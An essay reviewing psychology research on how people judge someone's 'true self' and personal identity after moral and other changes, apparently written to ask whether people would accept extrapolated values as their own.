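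But losing one's memories also scored much higher than gaining a super-memory (0.67 against −0.28), and bad changes scored higher than good ones for every kind of trait except physical appearance. The children may have been reacting to loss in general, or they may think that good qualities of every kind are the essential ones. Strohminger and colleagues cite evidence for the second possibility. Both Americans and Japanese expected bad traits, including poor eyesight as well as unkindness, to correct themselves over time.

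### Good essences and bad ones

The best evidence for essentialism comes from judgments about things that aren't people. Participants thought nations, rock bands, universities, scientific papers and conferences kept more of their identity when they improved than when they got worse. When a nation had good laws in some regions and bad laws in others, participants tended to think the good laws reflected its true essence. Strohminger and colleagues point out that people are unlikely to be motivated to believe that all conferences are good deep down.

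But essentialism doesn't explain why the essence should be good, or why goodness in a person should mean moral goodness. One suggestion is that people think of an essence as having a purpose. A band exists to make good music, and perhaps people think that humans exist to be good to one another. Another suggestion is that moral traits matter most to relationships. Heiphetz, Strohminger and Young (2017) found that the more participants expected a change to affect someone's relationships, the more they thought it changed who the person was. This helps explain why moral traits seem important to who someone is, but cruelty affects relationships too, so it doesn't explain why people think the true self is kind.

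People don't see a good essence in everything, either. De Freitas and colleagues note that people often attribute bad essences to groups they dislike, while still seeing individual members as good deep down. Participants will also accept that an individual is bad deep down if a story describes him as "fundamentally evil". As of the 2017 review, this was the only manipulation known to remove the usual tendency. Even then, participants were less inclined to see a bad true self than they were to see a good one when the story didn't say what the person was like deep down.

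Some people may judge differently without any prompting. People who score high on psychopathy don't treat morality as the most important part of someone's identity. Strohminger suggests that most people may see psychopaths, or members of groups they hate, as bad at their core, though nobody in the discussion had evidence on this. If they do, they would probably also expect those people's extrapolated values to be bad.

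### Giving strangers the benefit of the doubt

Faraci and Shoemaker, in *Good Selves, True Selves*, doubt that people always presume the true self is good. They gave each of 307 people one of four stories about Tom, a proud racist. In two, he grew up on an isolated island in the Louisiana bayous, where people taught him that he had a duty to humiliate non-white people. In the other two, he grew up in New Orleans, where people taught him to respect everyone, but chose racism as an adult. In each story, Tom sees a black man who has fallen over and either spits on him, as his beliefs require, or helps him up despite them.

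Participants blamed Tom less for the spitting if he grew up on the island (about 5.5 out of 7, against 6.6), and they thought it expressed his true self less. But the island upbringing didn't reduce how much they thought helping the man expressed his true self. A statistical analysis suggested that judgments about the true self accounted for the pattern of praise and blame. These results fit the idea that people presume the true self is good.

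The two New Orleans stories are harder to fit with the idea that people see the true self as good. Participants' blame ratings for Tom's spitting averaged 6.6, but their praise ratings for his helping averaged only 4.3. If they thought he was good deep down, they should arguably have been quicker to credit the help than to condemn the spitting. Faraci and Shoemaker compare this with Knobe's story of a company chairman who doesn't care how his policy will affect the environment. People say he harmed the environment intentionally if the side effect is bad, but they don't say he helped it intentionally if the side effect is good.

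Faraci and Shoemaker propose that people give others the benefit of the doubt. They blame a bad act on an outside cause, such as a bad upbringing or a fit of rage, when one is easy to find, and otherwise blame the person. This may be because people believe others are good deep down, or because observers who have nothing to lose are just being decent.

I don't think the comparison between the New Orleans stories is very strong evidence. Tom follows his convictions when he spits and goes against them when he helps, so the spitting might look more like him for that reason alone. Spitting on someone may also be worse than helping him up is good, which Faraci and Shoemaker admit they can't rule out. But their proposal would explain why, in Lee and Feldman's results, the story about alcoholism followed the usual pattern and the one about the boss reversed it. Alcoholism readily excuses someone's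 decline, but a boss who turns nasty has no comparable excuse.

The Tom stories are also closer to extrapolation than most of the others, because the island Tom lacks moral knowledge. Observers seem to see a bad value as less a person's own if the person holds it out of ignorance, so they may be willing to leave such values out of an extrapolation. Tom himself might disagree, since he is proud of his racism. Faraci and Shoemaker suspect that the man he spat on would be less forgiving than someone reading about it at a computer.

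### What a person endorses on reflection

Many philosophers have explained the real self without reference to goodness. In Harry Frankfurt's account, an addict may want a drug and also want not to act on that desire. The second desire determines which side of the conflict the addict identifies with. An addict who is wholeheartedly happy to be moved by the craving has made it his own. Other philosophers, such as Gary Watson, look to people's judgments about what is worth doing. All these philosophers ask how a desire or action relates to the rest of a person's mind, and a bad desire can pass that test as easily as a good one.

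Railton's theory has a similar structure to Frankfurt's, since the advisor's wishes concern what the actual person should want. But Frankfurt's addict already has the higher desire, while Railton's theory appeals to a desire the person would have under ideal conditions. Extrapolated values can therefore be far from what someone endorses now, even if ordinary people identify the true self with reflection.

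It seems they mostly don't. Faraci and Shoemaker break down the answers about Mark, whose feelings about homosexuality conflict with his beliefs. The figures are approximate percentages, and the last column is 100 minus the sum of the other two.

| Story | Participants | Only his feelings are his true self | Both feelings and beliefs are | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evangelical attracted to men | Liberals | 57 | 30 | 13 |
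| Evangelical attracted to men | Conservatives | 26 | 42 | 32 |
| Humanist who dislikes the thought of same-sex couples | Liberals | 38 | 43 | 19 |
| Humanist who dislikes the thought of same-sex couples | Conservatives | 68 | 20 | 12 |

At least two thirds of every group counted Mark's feelings as part of his true self, including feelings he was trying to overcome. At most a third of any group gave the answer in the last column, which most people would have chosen if they identified the true self with considered belief. Shoemaker's own account fits these answers better, because it treats both what people care about and what they judge valuable as parts of the deep self, and allows that the two can conflict.

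If the real self were simply what a person decides on after reflection, participants would have judged John the assassin equally weak for failing to carry out a killing and for failing to quit. They saw much less weakness when he failed to kill.

This is another reason to doubt that people will recognize extrapolated values as their own simply because the values come from their own reflection. It doesn't refute Frankfurt, who was trying to explain what makes a desire someone's own, because most people could be wrong about that.

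### Whether there is a true self

Strohminger and colleagues end their review by arguing that the true self is a fiction, though possibly a useful one. Their first reason is that what people count as someone's true self depends on their own values, so a liberal and a conservative can see different true selves in the same man. Their second is that no evidence seems able to disprove the belief, since people will say that someone thoroughly miserable and dishonest is good deep down. Strohminger later explained that they added this argument only because the journal's editor insisted. All three would have preferred to stay agnostic, but Strohminger was glad of the push in retrospect.

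Sparby, Edelhäuser and Weger (2019), in *The True Self. Critique, Nature, and Method*, object that it isn't clear what "subjective" means here. People's values could be arbitrary, or their culture or biology could determine them, and these would have different consequences. The objection is fair, but it doesn't answer the main point that observers disagree and nothing about Mark seems to settle who is right. They propose that the true self is a principle that organizes a person's development, and that people could study it by combining philosophical reflection with introspection. This would be quite different from what the vignette studies asked about.

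The phrase "true self" may well cover several ideas. Sparby and colleagues list nine that philosophers and religious thinkers have connected with the self, including an immortal soul, the voice of conscience, a life story and something people have to create. Children's descriptions don't match the vignette studies very well. In *What It Means to Be Oneself*, Nartova-Bochaver, Bayramyan and colleagues (2021) asked 330 Russian pupils aged 7 to 17 what it means to be oneself. The adolescents mostly wrote about not putting on a false self and about thinking and acting independently. None of the categories the researchers drew from the answers was about being good. People may mean sincerity when they talk about being themselves, and think of goodness only when an experimenter asks what lies deep inside someone else.

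Brent Strickland defends a more modest conception of the true self in *Is there really no such thing as the true self?*, published by the International Cognition & Culture Institute. The Vikings were wrong to think that Thor threw lightning, but their word for lightning still referred to something real. In the same way, "true self" might refer to the desires a person has that aim at a meaningful life, even if people have many false beliefs about it. Strickland thinks researchers could identify these desires by asking people what makes their lives meaningful, or what they regret when they are dying. He cites a nurse's account of her patients' regrets, such as working too much and neglecting friends, but this evidence is suggestive rather than systematic.

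Strohminger is open to this version but would drop the term "true self" because it suggests something fixed and hidden inside a person. If the true self is a fiction, Fred can't be wrong when he says that an extrapolated wish isn't part of it. If Strickland is right, he can be wrong, because people who chase money for decades and regret it on their deathbeds have misjudged which of their desires mattered most to them.

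## Which changes people see as leaving someone the same person

People often say that someone has changed so much that he "isn't the same person". This is different from saying that a new trait doesn't come from deep inside him. If a man takes up chess at fifty because of a neighbor, people would still consider him the same person. An extrapolated value might likewise be learned from outside and new to someone without making them a different person. That depends partly on which changes people think leave someone the same person.

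### Moral traits and the rest of the mind

Philosophers since John Locke have often tied a person's identity to memory. *The essential moral self* (Strohminger and Nichols, 2014) used five online studies of Americans to test whether ordinary people do the same. In the first, 148 people read about Jim, an accountant who survives a car crash in 2049 because doctors replace the damaged parts of his brain with stock tissue. In one version, he thinks and acts as before. In each of the others, he has lost one thing, such as his memories or his moral conscience, but is otherwise unchanged. Participants rated the statement "The transplant recipient is still Jim" from 1 (completely agree) to 7 (completely disagree).

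People mostly agreed that he was still Jim when he had lost nothing (an average of 2.3) or only the ability to recognize objects (2.7). Losing all his memories or all his desires raised the average to 3.7, still just on the side of agreement. Losing his conscience raised it to 4.8, the only loss that made people doubt on the whole that he was Jim. When participants explained their answers, 61 percent of those who read about the lost conscience said that morality gives a person his identity, while 34 percent of those who read about the lost memories said this about memory.

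In the second study, 209 people imagined pills that each permanently remove one trait, and rated how different the person would be on a scale from 0 to 100. Moral traits averaged 61, personality 52, and desires, memories and perception about 40. Losing cherished memories of time with one's parents scored 53, but losing memories of commuting to work scored 22. Losing the ability to recognize loved ones scored 69, while losing the ability to recognize celebrities, a similar deficit, scored 19. Strohminger and Nichols conclude that a memory matters to identity mainly when it connects someone to other people.

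Two other studies asked about souls and reincarnation. When 318 people imagined Jim's soul moving into a new body, they expected his moral traits to go with it more than his memories or tastes, and hardly expected his physical traits to go at all. Those who didn't believe in souls answered the same way as those who did. In the other study, 118 people chose which of two traits was more likely to survive reincarnation. They chose each of the ten moral traits, including the least popular, "wholesome", more often than any of the ten other personality traits, such as "smart" and "creative".

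In the last study, which used the most ordinary scenario, 79 participants each imagined meeting an old friend after 40 years and rated how much various changes had altered the friend's true self. Moral changes averaged 62 out of 100, and each scored higher than every non-moral change. Common changes scored slightly higher than rare ones, which counts against the idea that moral traits matter because moral change is unusual.

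Good moral changes in the friend also scored high. The seven clearly bad moral changes, such as becoming racist or cruel, averaged about 65, and the other seven, such as becoming honest, generous or more spiritual, averaged about 60. In the pill study, removing psychopathy scored 74, more than removing empathy. So people think moral improvement also changes who someone is. They see a friend who has become generous as more deeply changed than one who has become adventurous, the personality change with the highest score. This matters for a proposal like Yudkowsky's, in which people both learn facts and grow morally.

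Feldman and Wong (2025), in *Essential moral self remains unchallenged*, reported a successful replication of the research and added comparisons between morality, ideology and religion. FORRT's *The essential moral self*, a page in an online atlas of replications, also lists the outcome as successful. The added comparisons are useful because long reflection could well change someone's politics or faith but not their honesty or kindness. In the original pill study, religious piety scored lowest of the twelve moral traits, at 52, but still above most memories and tastes.

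### Families of people with dementia

None of those participants had seen anyone take a pill that removes empathy, but some diseases have a similar effect. Strohminger and Nichols (2015), in *Neurodegeneration and Identity*, therefore studied families in which someone had Alzheimer's disease, frontotemporal dementia or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS). They chose Alzheimer's for its effects on memory, frontotemporal dementia for its effects on morality, and ALS as a comparison because it mainly affects the body. The study included 248 relatives (Association for Psychological Science, *How Others See Our Identity Depends on Moral Traits, Not Memory*) from online support networks (The New Republic, *Would You Rather Lose Your Morals or Your Memory?*). They listed the patient's symptoms and answered questions such as whether the patient ever seemed like a stranger.

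Relatives thought that patients with frontotemporal dementia had changed the most and those with ALS the least. When Strohminger and Nichols separated the effects of the symptoms statistically, they found that moral damage did most to make patients seem like different people. Memory loss had no measurable effect. These findings agree with the results from the stories about Jim, and they come from people who had watched someone they knew well change. But every change in the study was a decline caused by illness, and the relatives answered for the patients, who might have felt they were still themselves.

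In *Identity Is Essentially Moral*, Strohminger (2018) describes the actor Gene Wilder, who died with Alzheimer's disease. His nephew insisted that the illness had never taken over Wilder's gentle personality. Strohminger argues that people make such judgments because they think about identity mainly to keep track of moral agents, rather than to tell individuals apart. We need to know whether we can still trust and cooperate with someone, and we learn more about this from a change in their conscience than from a change in their taste in music.

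If this is right, judgments about identity are partly about what someone is like to deal with, which is a reason to be careful in applying them to people's own extrapolated values. A wife may see her husband as a stranger because she can no longer rely on him, but he doesn't need to decide whether to cooperate with himself.

### Changes for the worse and for the better

Strohminger and Nichols mention Phineas Gage, a railroad worker who survived an 1848 explosion that drove an iron rod through his head. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Who Are You?*, he had been conscientious and amiable but became irreverent and profane, and his friends said he was "no longer Gage". Philosophers often use the case to argue that a large enough change makes someone a different person. Historians dispute parts of the popular version, but it still works as a thought experiment.

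Tobia (2015), in *Personal identity and the Phineas Gage effect*, pointed out that Gage changed for the worse, so the case can't show whether the size of the change or its direction matters. Tobia gave 140 people one of two stories. In one, Phineas is extremely kind before the accident and extremely cruel after it. The other reverses the order, so the size of the change is the same in both.

To make sure participants were thinking about identity in the strict sense, Tobia added two people who disagree about the story. Art thinks Phineas has changed but is still the same person, while Bart thinks Phineas no longer exists and someone else has taken his place. Participants rated whom they agreed with on a scale from 1 (fully with Art) to 7 (fully with Bart). The average was 3.26 when Phineas became cruel and 2.61 when he became kind, a fairly small difference (*d* = 0.36).

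The second experiment used a case by the philosopher Derek Parfit. A young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals will inherit large estates and intends to give the land to the peasants. He worries that he'll lose his ideals, so he signs a document that will give the land away and that only his wife can cancel. He asks her to promise never to cancel it, even if he later begs her to, and to regard the man who begs as a corrupted version of himself. Years later he asks her to cancel it. In Tobia's reversed version, the young man is against socialism and signs a document to keep the land, and the older man wants to give it away.

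This case is unusually close to the alienation objection because, in both versions, the young man disowns his future values in advance and says that his present ideals are essential to him. Yet participants were more willing to treat the older man as the same person, free to release his wife from her promise, when he had come to favor giving the land away (2.85) than when he had changed in the opposite direction (3.63). Bystanders seem to give less weight to someone's advance rejection of a change if they approve of the new values. Tobia assumed that participants would see generosity to the peasants as the improvement, which is reasonable, but some supporters of private property may have disagreed.

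Tobia also describes the novel *Flowers for Algernon*, in which surgery temporarily makes Charlie, a mentally disabled man, highly intelligent. One legal scholar thinks the surgery brings out Charlie's real identity, while a critic compares his later decline to a death. But Charlie ends the story much as he began it, so if only the size of a change mattered, the decline should be no more of a break in identity than the improvement.

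In a further experiment from Tobia's *Personal Identity, Direction of Change, and Neuroethics*, John volunteers for a research project that keeps his brain scans and personal memories. Only John has the right to have this material destroyed. After an accident and brain surgery, his character reverses, and the man who wakes up wants all of it destroyed. Participants were less willing to let him have it destroyed if he had turned cruel than if he had turned kind. The table shows the averages from all three experiments and from another by Joshua Knobe. Higher numbers mean a stronger tendency to say that the later man is not the earlier one.

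| Experiment | Change for the worse | Change for the better |
|---|---|---|
| Phineas, still the same person? (Tobia) | 3.26 | 2.61 |
| Nobleman, free to release his wife? (Tobia) | 3.63 | 2.85 |
| John, allowed to destroy the data? (Tobia) | 3.80 | 2.77 |
| Phineas, the same in one sense but ultimately not truly Phineas? (Knobe) | 5.5 | 4.6 |

All of Tobia's averages are below 4, the middle of the scale, so on the whole people agreed with Art that the man was the same person, even when he had become cruel. They were surer of this when he had improved.

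All these characters also change because of an injury or simply with time. In the Brains Blog's *Neuroethics Symposium on Tobia's "Personal Identity, Direction of Change, and Neuroethics"*, Jennifer Rowe asks whether people would be more willing to call the later Gage the same man if he knowingly embraced his new character. Tobia's stories don't settle this, but the answer would be useful here because extrapolated selves are supposed to endorse their values after thinking them through.

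### What people mean by "not the same person"

The claim that the man after the accident isn't Phineas is strange if taken literally. Knobe points out in *Personal Identity and Dual Character Concepts* that nobody would expect a bank to refuse him access to Phineas's account on the ground that he is someone else. So what do people mean by it?

Knobe compares the remark with things people say about concepts that seem to have two sets of criteria. Suppose a physics professor runs experiments and writes papers but won't give up a theory whatever the evidence. People tend to agree that there is a sense in which she is clearly a scientist, but also that she is ultimately not a scientist at all. She meets the ordinary criteria but lacks the values they think science is about. People also find this kind of two-part statement sensible about a friend or a poem, but not about a second cousin, because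 they don't associate any ideal with being one.

Knobe suggests that people think about individuals in the same way. They form a view of what Phineas is "really all about", and when he becomes cruel they judge that he has stopped living up to it. A later version of him can also come closer to it than he does now. This judgment isn't about similarity, because nothing can be more like Phineas than Phineas himself.

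To test the idea, Knobe gave 205 people one of Tobia's two stories about Phineas and asked whether they agreed that there is a sense in which the man is clearly still Phineas, but that he is ultimately not truly Phineas at all. The average was 5.5 out of 7 when Phineas became cruel and 4.6 when he became kind. So people who had been unwilling to side with Bart were quite willing to accept a sentence that made both claims. Many also accepted it when Phineas became kind, though their answers varied widely. Knobe thinks this is because some people see a cruel man's cruelty as who he really is, while others believe there was something better in him.

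The account also explains why "he isn't himself any more" sounds like criticism. Saying that Phineas isn't Phineas insults him because he, unlike a stranger, ought to live up to what Phineas stands for.

If Knobe is right, these sentences should have little to do with who may use the bank account. In support, he cites an experiment by Earp, Latham and Tobia. In it, Robin signs a document refusing resuscitation in certain conditions. She later develops dementia, which takes away either her good traits or her bad ones, and then catches pneumonia. Participants were no less inclined to have the doctors follow the document when she had lost her good traits than when she had lost her bad ones.

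This looks inconsistent with the experiments on John's data and the nobleman's promise, in which the direction of the change did affect what people thought should happen. But in those experiments, Art and Bart each connected a view about identity with a view about what was allowed. Someone who simply disliked a cruel man destroying a kind man's records had to side with Bart, and so appeared to believe that John was gone. The experiment on Robin seems the better test, though it's only one experiment, and people may have strong views about its subject, medical treatment.

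Knobe's account makes it harder to interpret someone who rejects their extrapolated values by saying "that wouldn't be me". They may mean that the values are foreign to them, or only that the values are bad and that holding them would betray what they stand for. In the second case, they are refusing to endorse the values, and we learn little about whether they recognize them as their own. The account is encouraging in one respect, because if a person can fall short of what they are all about, they might accept some extrapolated values as more truly theirs than the ones they have now.

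### Imagining changes in oneself

Strohminger and Nichols suspected that people might judge themselves by different standards than they use for others. A woman who lost all her memories would probably feel lost, while her friends might find her much the same. *Personal change and the continuity of the self* (Molouki and Bartels, 2017) reports five online studies of how people judge themselves.

In Study 1, 292 people considered changes to each of 40 of their own characteristics, which fell into five categories: morality, personality, preferences, experiences and memories. The morality category included "values" and "beliefs" as well as honesty, humility, selflessness and religious faith. One group imagined each characteristic changing in an unspecified way, a second imagined it improving, and a third imagined it worsening. Participants completed sentences such as "If my values change, I will…"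 on a scale from 0 ("really be myself") to 100 ("not at all be myself"), so high scores mean that the change would disrupt the person's sense of continuity.

The table shows the scores for unspecified changes beside those that Strohminger and Nichols collected about other people. The lists of traits differed, so the order of the categories is more informative than the exact scores.

| Kind of trait | Pill removes it from someone | Old friend has changed | Unspecified change in oneself |
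|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 61 | 62 | 63 |
| Personality | 52 | 45 | 48 |
| Preferences | 40 | 31 | 37 |
| Memories | 39 | 36 | 26 |
| Experiences | not asked | not asked | 31 |

People gave morality the highest score for themselves too. Memories came last, the opposite of what Strohminger and Nichols had suspected. So bystanders' judgments about which traits matter most seem a fair guide to how people think about themselves. But answers varied widely. The standard deviation for moral traits was 34 points, so many answers must have been well above or below 63.

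The direction of the change also mattered. Across all 40 characteristics, imagined improvement averaged 27, unspecified change 44 and worsening 50. Improvement scored fairly low in every category, including morality. Worsening was much more disruptive for morality and personality than for the other three categories.

Unspecified change scored almost as high as worsening, which is odd because people generally expect to improve. Molouki and Bartels suggest that this expectation may be the reason. People who take it for granted that they'll grow wiser or kinder may not think of that as a change, so when a researcher mentions "change" they may think of something unexpected and probably bad. Molouki and Bartels didn't test this explanation.

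### What people expect and want

Molouki and Bartels next ran two studies to test whether improvement is always easy to accept or whether that depends on what people think will happen to them. In Study 2, 299 people picked, from the same 40 characteristics, the ones they most expected to improve, to stay the same and to worsen. They then imagined their top choice from each list improving, staying the same and worsening, which gave nine ratings per person. In Study 3, 310 people did the same with the characteristics they most wanted to improve and most wanted to keep the same. Molouki and Bartels left out a third list because few people want any of their characteristics to worsen.

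| The characteristic then… | Expected to improve | Expected to stay the same | Expected to worsen | Wanted to improve | Wanted to stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improves | 18.8 | 25.9 | 42.5 | 14.7 | 18.0 |
| Stays the same | 34.2 | 18.5 | 33.3 | 32.8 | 14.0 |
| Worsens | 69.1 | 72.3 | 39.5 | 67.8 | 74.3 |

Expectations made a large difference to how people felt about getting worse. A characteristic's decline scored 72 when they had expected it to stay the same and about 40 when they had expected the decline. They also found improvement harder to accept when they expected decline. In that case it scored 43, no better than the decline itself. Molouki and Bartels give the example of someone who looked younger every year, which would be welcome but stranger than ordinary aging.

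When a characteristic that people wanted to improve stayed as it was, the score rose from 15 to 33, so people can feel less like themselves because they haven't changed. But when a characteristic they wanted to keep the same improved instead, the score rose only from 14 to 18. So people could feel that they would still be themselves after an improvement they hadn't wished for.

Both results bear on Yudkowsky's condition that people should become more like the people they wished they were. Such changes had the lowest scores in the "wanted to improve" column, and failing to make them was a drawback. Dropping the condition might not matter much, as long as people saw the changes they hadn't asked for as improvements. A bigger problem could be that few people have any expectations about what they would value after learning everything.

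People seem to expect and want the least change in moral traits. When participants in Study 2 picked a moral trait, they put it on the "stay the same" list 59 percent of the time, the "improve" list 26 percent of the time, and the "worsen" list 15 percent of the time. In Study 3, they put 79 percent of the moral traits they picked on the list to keep the same. These figures come from forced choices among 40 characteristics, so they don't show that people have no wish to become morally better, a question other researchers have studied directly.

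In Studies 4 and 5, Molouki and Bartels tested whether people found improvement less disruptive simply because they had less room to improve. Someone who already thinks she is very honest has much more room to become less honest than more honest. The researchers repeated the two experiments and also asked people to rate the current level of each characteristic. People rated the characteristics they wanted to keep the same higher (76 out of 100) than those they wanted to improve (52). The effects of expectation and desire remained after controlling for these ratings and for the category of each characteristic.

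### The future self and the ideal self

Another possibility was that people weren't thinking about continuity at all. Someone who says she would really be herself if she became more patient may only mean that she would be more like the person she wants to be, which psychologists call her ideal self. The ideal self differs from the future self, the person she expects to become.

Molouki and Bartels tested this by changing the scale for half of the participants in Studies 4 and 5, who rated each change from 0 ("exactly the person I would ideally like to be") to 100 ("not at all the person I would ideally like to be"). If the other half had actually been rating their ideal selves, the two sets of answers should have matched. The averages below are from the 399 participants in Study 4.

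| The characteristic then… | Not myself (0 to 100) | Not my ideal (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Improves | 25.9 | 20.1 |
| Stays the same | 20.6 | 36.6 |
| Worsens | 59.6 | 72.0 |

The answers to the two questions didn't match. Staying the same left people close to themselves but further from their ideal, as expected if the questions measure different things. The answers also differed between the two scales in Study 5, which asked 361 people about desires. But the general pattern was similar on both scales, with worsening scoring by far the worst, so how people picture their future selves probably includes some of what they hope for.

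In the middle column, improvement seems to leave people feeling roughly as much like themselves as no change does, and sometimes slightly less. In Study 4, people felt slightly less like themselves with improvement than with no change, and the difference was reliable. The two were equal in Study 2, and improvement came out slightly better in Study 3. Molouki and Bartels's reading of Study 1, that people "do not treat improvement as much of a change at all", is therefore slightly too optimistic.

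Molouki and Bartels conclude that people judge continuity by comparing a change with the course they expect their lives to take. In an example they borrow from earlier work on objects, an iceberg can be the same iceberg after shrinking but not after growing, while the reverse is true of a child. Similarly, a new student may see herself as someone who will become more learned, and would feel less like herself if four years of college taught her nothing. People usually expect to improve, but the expected course differs from person to person, so Molouki and Bartels don't think they need a fixed, good essence to explain their results.

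This differs from Knobe's account, which says that people compare a change with what someone is really about. The two accounts make the same prediction about most improvements but different predictions when a person expects to decline. In those cases the data favor the idea of an expected course, since improvement was as disruptive as decline. But people expected decline in only 15 percent of the moral traits they picked, compared with 76 percent of the memories, and forgetting things may have little to do with what anyone thinks they stand for. Knobe's account may be better for morality, and the expected course better for everything else.

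### Good changes as self-discovery

Everyone in those studies imagined changes that hadn't happened. Bench, Schlegel and colleagues (2015) asked about real ones in *Thinking About Change in the Self and Others*. In their first study, 95 students wrote about a way they or a close friend had changed. They rated how good the change was and how much it came from the person discovering who they were inside. The better they rated the change, the more they saw it as a discovery (a correlation of 0.60).

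One student described a shy friend who became a confident cheerleading captain and stayed humble, and another described a friend who started going to parties and talking about people behind their backs. Five coders who didn't know the writers or the hypothesis read all the essays, and they also saw the better changes as discoveries more often (a correlation of 0.77). So the link between improvement and discovery doesn't depend on people wanting to flatter themselves or their friends.

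In the second study, the researchers asked 186 students to describe either a positive or a negative change. Agreement that the change was a discovery averaged 5.60 out of 7 for positive changes and 3.80 for negative ones. Whether the students wrote about themselves or a friend made no detectable difference. This is probably the best evidence that the findings about strangers also apply to how people judge themselves, because the two groups answered the same questions about real events.

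People can also see themselves as the same person after a change by treating it as a discovery. Someone who says "I found out that I care about animals" implies that she cared about them before she knew it. Proponents of extrapolation theories would like her to say roughly the same about her extrapolated values.

But the students chose which changes to write about. For a positive change, they may have thought of something they had worked for, and for a negative one, a habit they had slipped into. The difference in their answers could therefore come from effort or choice as well as from how good the change was. Bench and colleagues acknowledge that a strict test would have to assign people to undergo a good or a bad change. The students also judged each change in retrospect, with the values they had after it.

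### Labels and single changes

Most of these experiments change only one thing. The pills remove a single trait, and participants in Molouki and Bartels's studies imagined their honesty improving while everything else presumably stayed the same. Extrapolation would change many things at once. Someone who learned all the facts might revise their religion, politics and ambitions together, and it isn't clear how to combine the scores for each change. The combined changes might make the person seem like a stranger, or they might fit together so well that the result seemed more natural than any one of them alone.

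A more serious problem is that participants who imagined an improvement in their values were told that the change was good, but not what the new values would be. They had to fill those in themselves, presumably with values they already admired. The score of 27 therefore measures how people feel about changes they approve of. Extrapolated values don't come labeled as improvements, or if they do, the label is the advisor's opinion and not the person's. A person who heard only that their values would be different would be closer to the group that imagined unspecified change, whose average for morality was 63.

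Even that comparison is uncertain, because Molouki and Bartels didn't give participants a reason for the changes they imagined. "Your values would change if you knew more" includes a reason, and it may sound enough like an improvement to lower the score. The study's results can't show how much difference a reason would make.

The word "improve" would also mean different things to different people. Tom, the proud racist from the island in the bayous, could easily imagine his values improving. He would probably picture himself doing his supposed duty more strictly and feel that he would still be himself. If someone told him that learning more would make him treat everyone as an equal, he might well rate that change near 100, even though almost everybody else calls it an improvement.

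## Whether people want their moral traits to change

Someone can accept a change as "still me" without wanting it. A man may be sure that he would still be himself if he gave a third of his income to charity, but not want to. Molouki and Bartels found that people thought improving a trait would leave them much the same person, even if they had wanted to keep that trait unchanged. But Yudkowsky's proposal lets people's character change only in ways they already wish for, so it would make them morally better only if they wish to be. And if an advisor mainly recommends more kindness, the advice may not appeal even to someone who would find kindness in character.

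### What people would change about themselves

In *Do People Want to Be More Moral?*, Sun and Goodwin (2020) asked 800 people to rate their own personality traits and say how much they wanted to change each one. Some of the traits came from the Big Five, broad dimensions psychologists use to describe personality, such as extraversion and emotional stability. Others were moral: honesty, fairness, loyalty, purity and morality in general. Another 958 people who knew the participants well rated them on the same traits and said how much they wanted those traits to change.

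Participants and their acquaintances both wanted less change in the more moral traits, such as honesty and compassion, than in traits like anxiety, sociability and productivity. *When deciding how to improve our personalities, moral character is not a priority* (Reynolds, 2020) gives figures for one of the two groups of participants. When they picked the three changes they most wanted, 48 percent included becoming less anxious, 44 percent becoming less depressed, 9 percent becoming more compassionate and 3 percent becoming more moral in general. Limiting people to three choices exaggerates the gap, since compassion may have come fourth on many lists.

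A larger study shows that the wish is weak but not absent. In *Which positive personality traits do people want to change?*, Gander and Wagner (2023) asked 2,792 German-speaking and 6,787 English-speaking adults about 24 "character strengths", admired traits such as kindness, creativity and perseverance. People rated each from −2 (wanting much less of it) to 2 (wanting much more). On average they wanted more of all 24, and the average wish was 0.62 standard deviations above "no change" in the German-speaking sample and 0.64 in the English-speaking one. Their wish for more honesty, kindness, fairness, forgiveness and humility was weaker than average, and their wish for more hope, zest, bravery and perseverance was stronger.

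In the German-speaking sample, 1,018 people then chose one strength to work on for eight weeks, from the five they most wanted to increase. Sixteen percent chose self-regulation, 14 percent zest and 12 percent hope, while 3 percent chose honesty, 1 percent kindness and less than 1 percent fairness. An even split would have given each strength 4.2 percent. These people had signed up for a program that promised to raise their well-being, so they may have cared about happiness more than most. But the English-speaking participants hadn't signed up for such a program, and they ranked the strengths in nearly the same order.

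### The moral changes people name

Those questionnaires asked about moral traits alongside everything else a person might want. Sun, Wilt, Meindl and colleagues (2023), in *How and Why People Want to Be More Moral*, asked 1,818 people directly for one change that would make them more moral, and then why they might make it. The most common goal was to become more compassionate. Kara-Yakoubian (2023), in *New study provides insights on people's motivations to be moral*, reports that becoming less reactive came second and becoming more honest third. Fred's hope of being rid of his hatred is therefore fairly ordinary.

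People described doing more good more often than doing less harm. To check whether the question had prompted this, the researchers asked half of the second sample how they could become "more morally good or less morally bad" and reversed the order for the other half. The first sample came from a website about moral psychology, whose visitors are probably more interested in morality than most people.

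How much people expected a change to improve their own well-being best predicted how motivated they were to make it. In *Motivations for taking the moral high ground*, a WashU interview with Jessie Sun, nearly half of the respondents were most motivated to improve for their own sake, and 16 percent for the sake of their immediate family. They expected honesty to bring fewer benefits than other changes, both to themselves and to others, and Sun suggests that they were thinking of white lies. Expecting benefits may motivate people to change, but people who already want to change may also exaggerate the benefits.

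Kara-Yakoubian adds that the researchers asked for changes people could make, not changes they were already trying to make. Two other studies followed people who had a specific goal. In *Moral Migration*, Hannikainen, Hudson and colleagues (2020) found that most participants wanted more concern for others and, especially, a better grasp of other people's perspectives. Participants with these goals changed faster over 15 weeks than those without them. In a program run by Kemmerly and Jayawickreme, 179 people learned their scores on compassion and conscientiousness, reflected briefly, and chose one trait to work on for five weeks. Nearly half (87) chose compassion.

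That is far more than the 9 percent who put compassion among their top three. Anxiety and depression weren't among the options here, and people who join such a program want to change something. Still, how much people want to change morally seems to depend a good deal on what other changes they are offered. Participants in both groups reported improvement, but without a control group Kemmerly and Jayawickreme can't tell how much of it was real.

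### Pills for kindness

Riis, Simmons and Goodwin (2008), in *Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals*, ran four studies of whether young, healthy people would take drugs to improve their social, emotional and mental traits. Medical Xpress' *Healthy people and enhancement drugs* (2008) mentions that many young people without a diagnosis already took Ritalin or Adderall to concentrate better.

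According to Mind Hacks' *Fearing pharmaceutical modifications* (2008), people rated how fundamental 19 traits were to a person's identity. Kindness ranked highest, followed by empathy, then self-confidence and mood, while reflexes and rote memory ranked lowest. The more fundamental people thought a trait was, the less willing they were to take a pill to improve it. For example, they were much more reluctant to improve their social comfort than their concentration. The concern they cited most was authenticity.

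Moral disapproval doesn't seem to explain the reluctance. People's moral judgments of an enhancement strongly predicted whether they wanted it to be legal, but not whether they would take it themselves.

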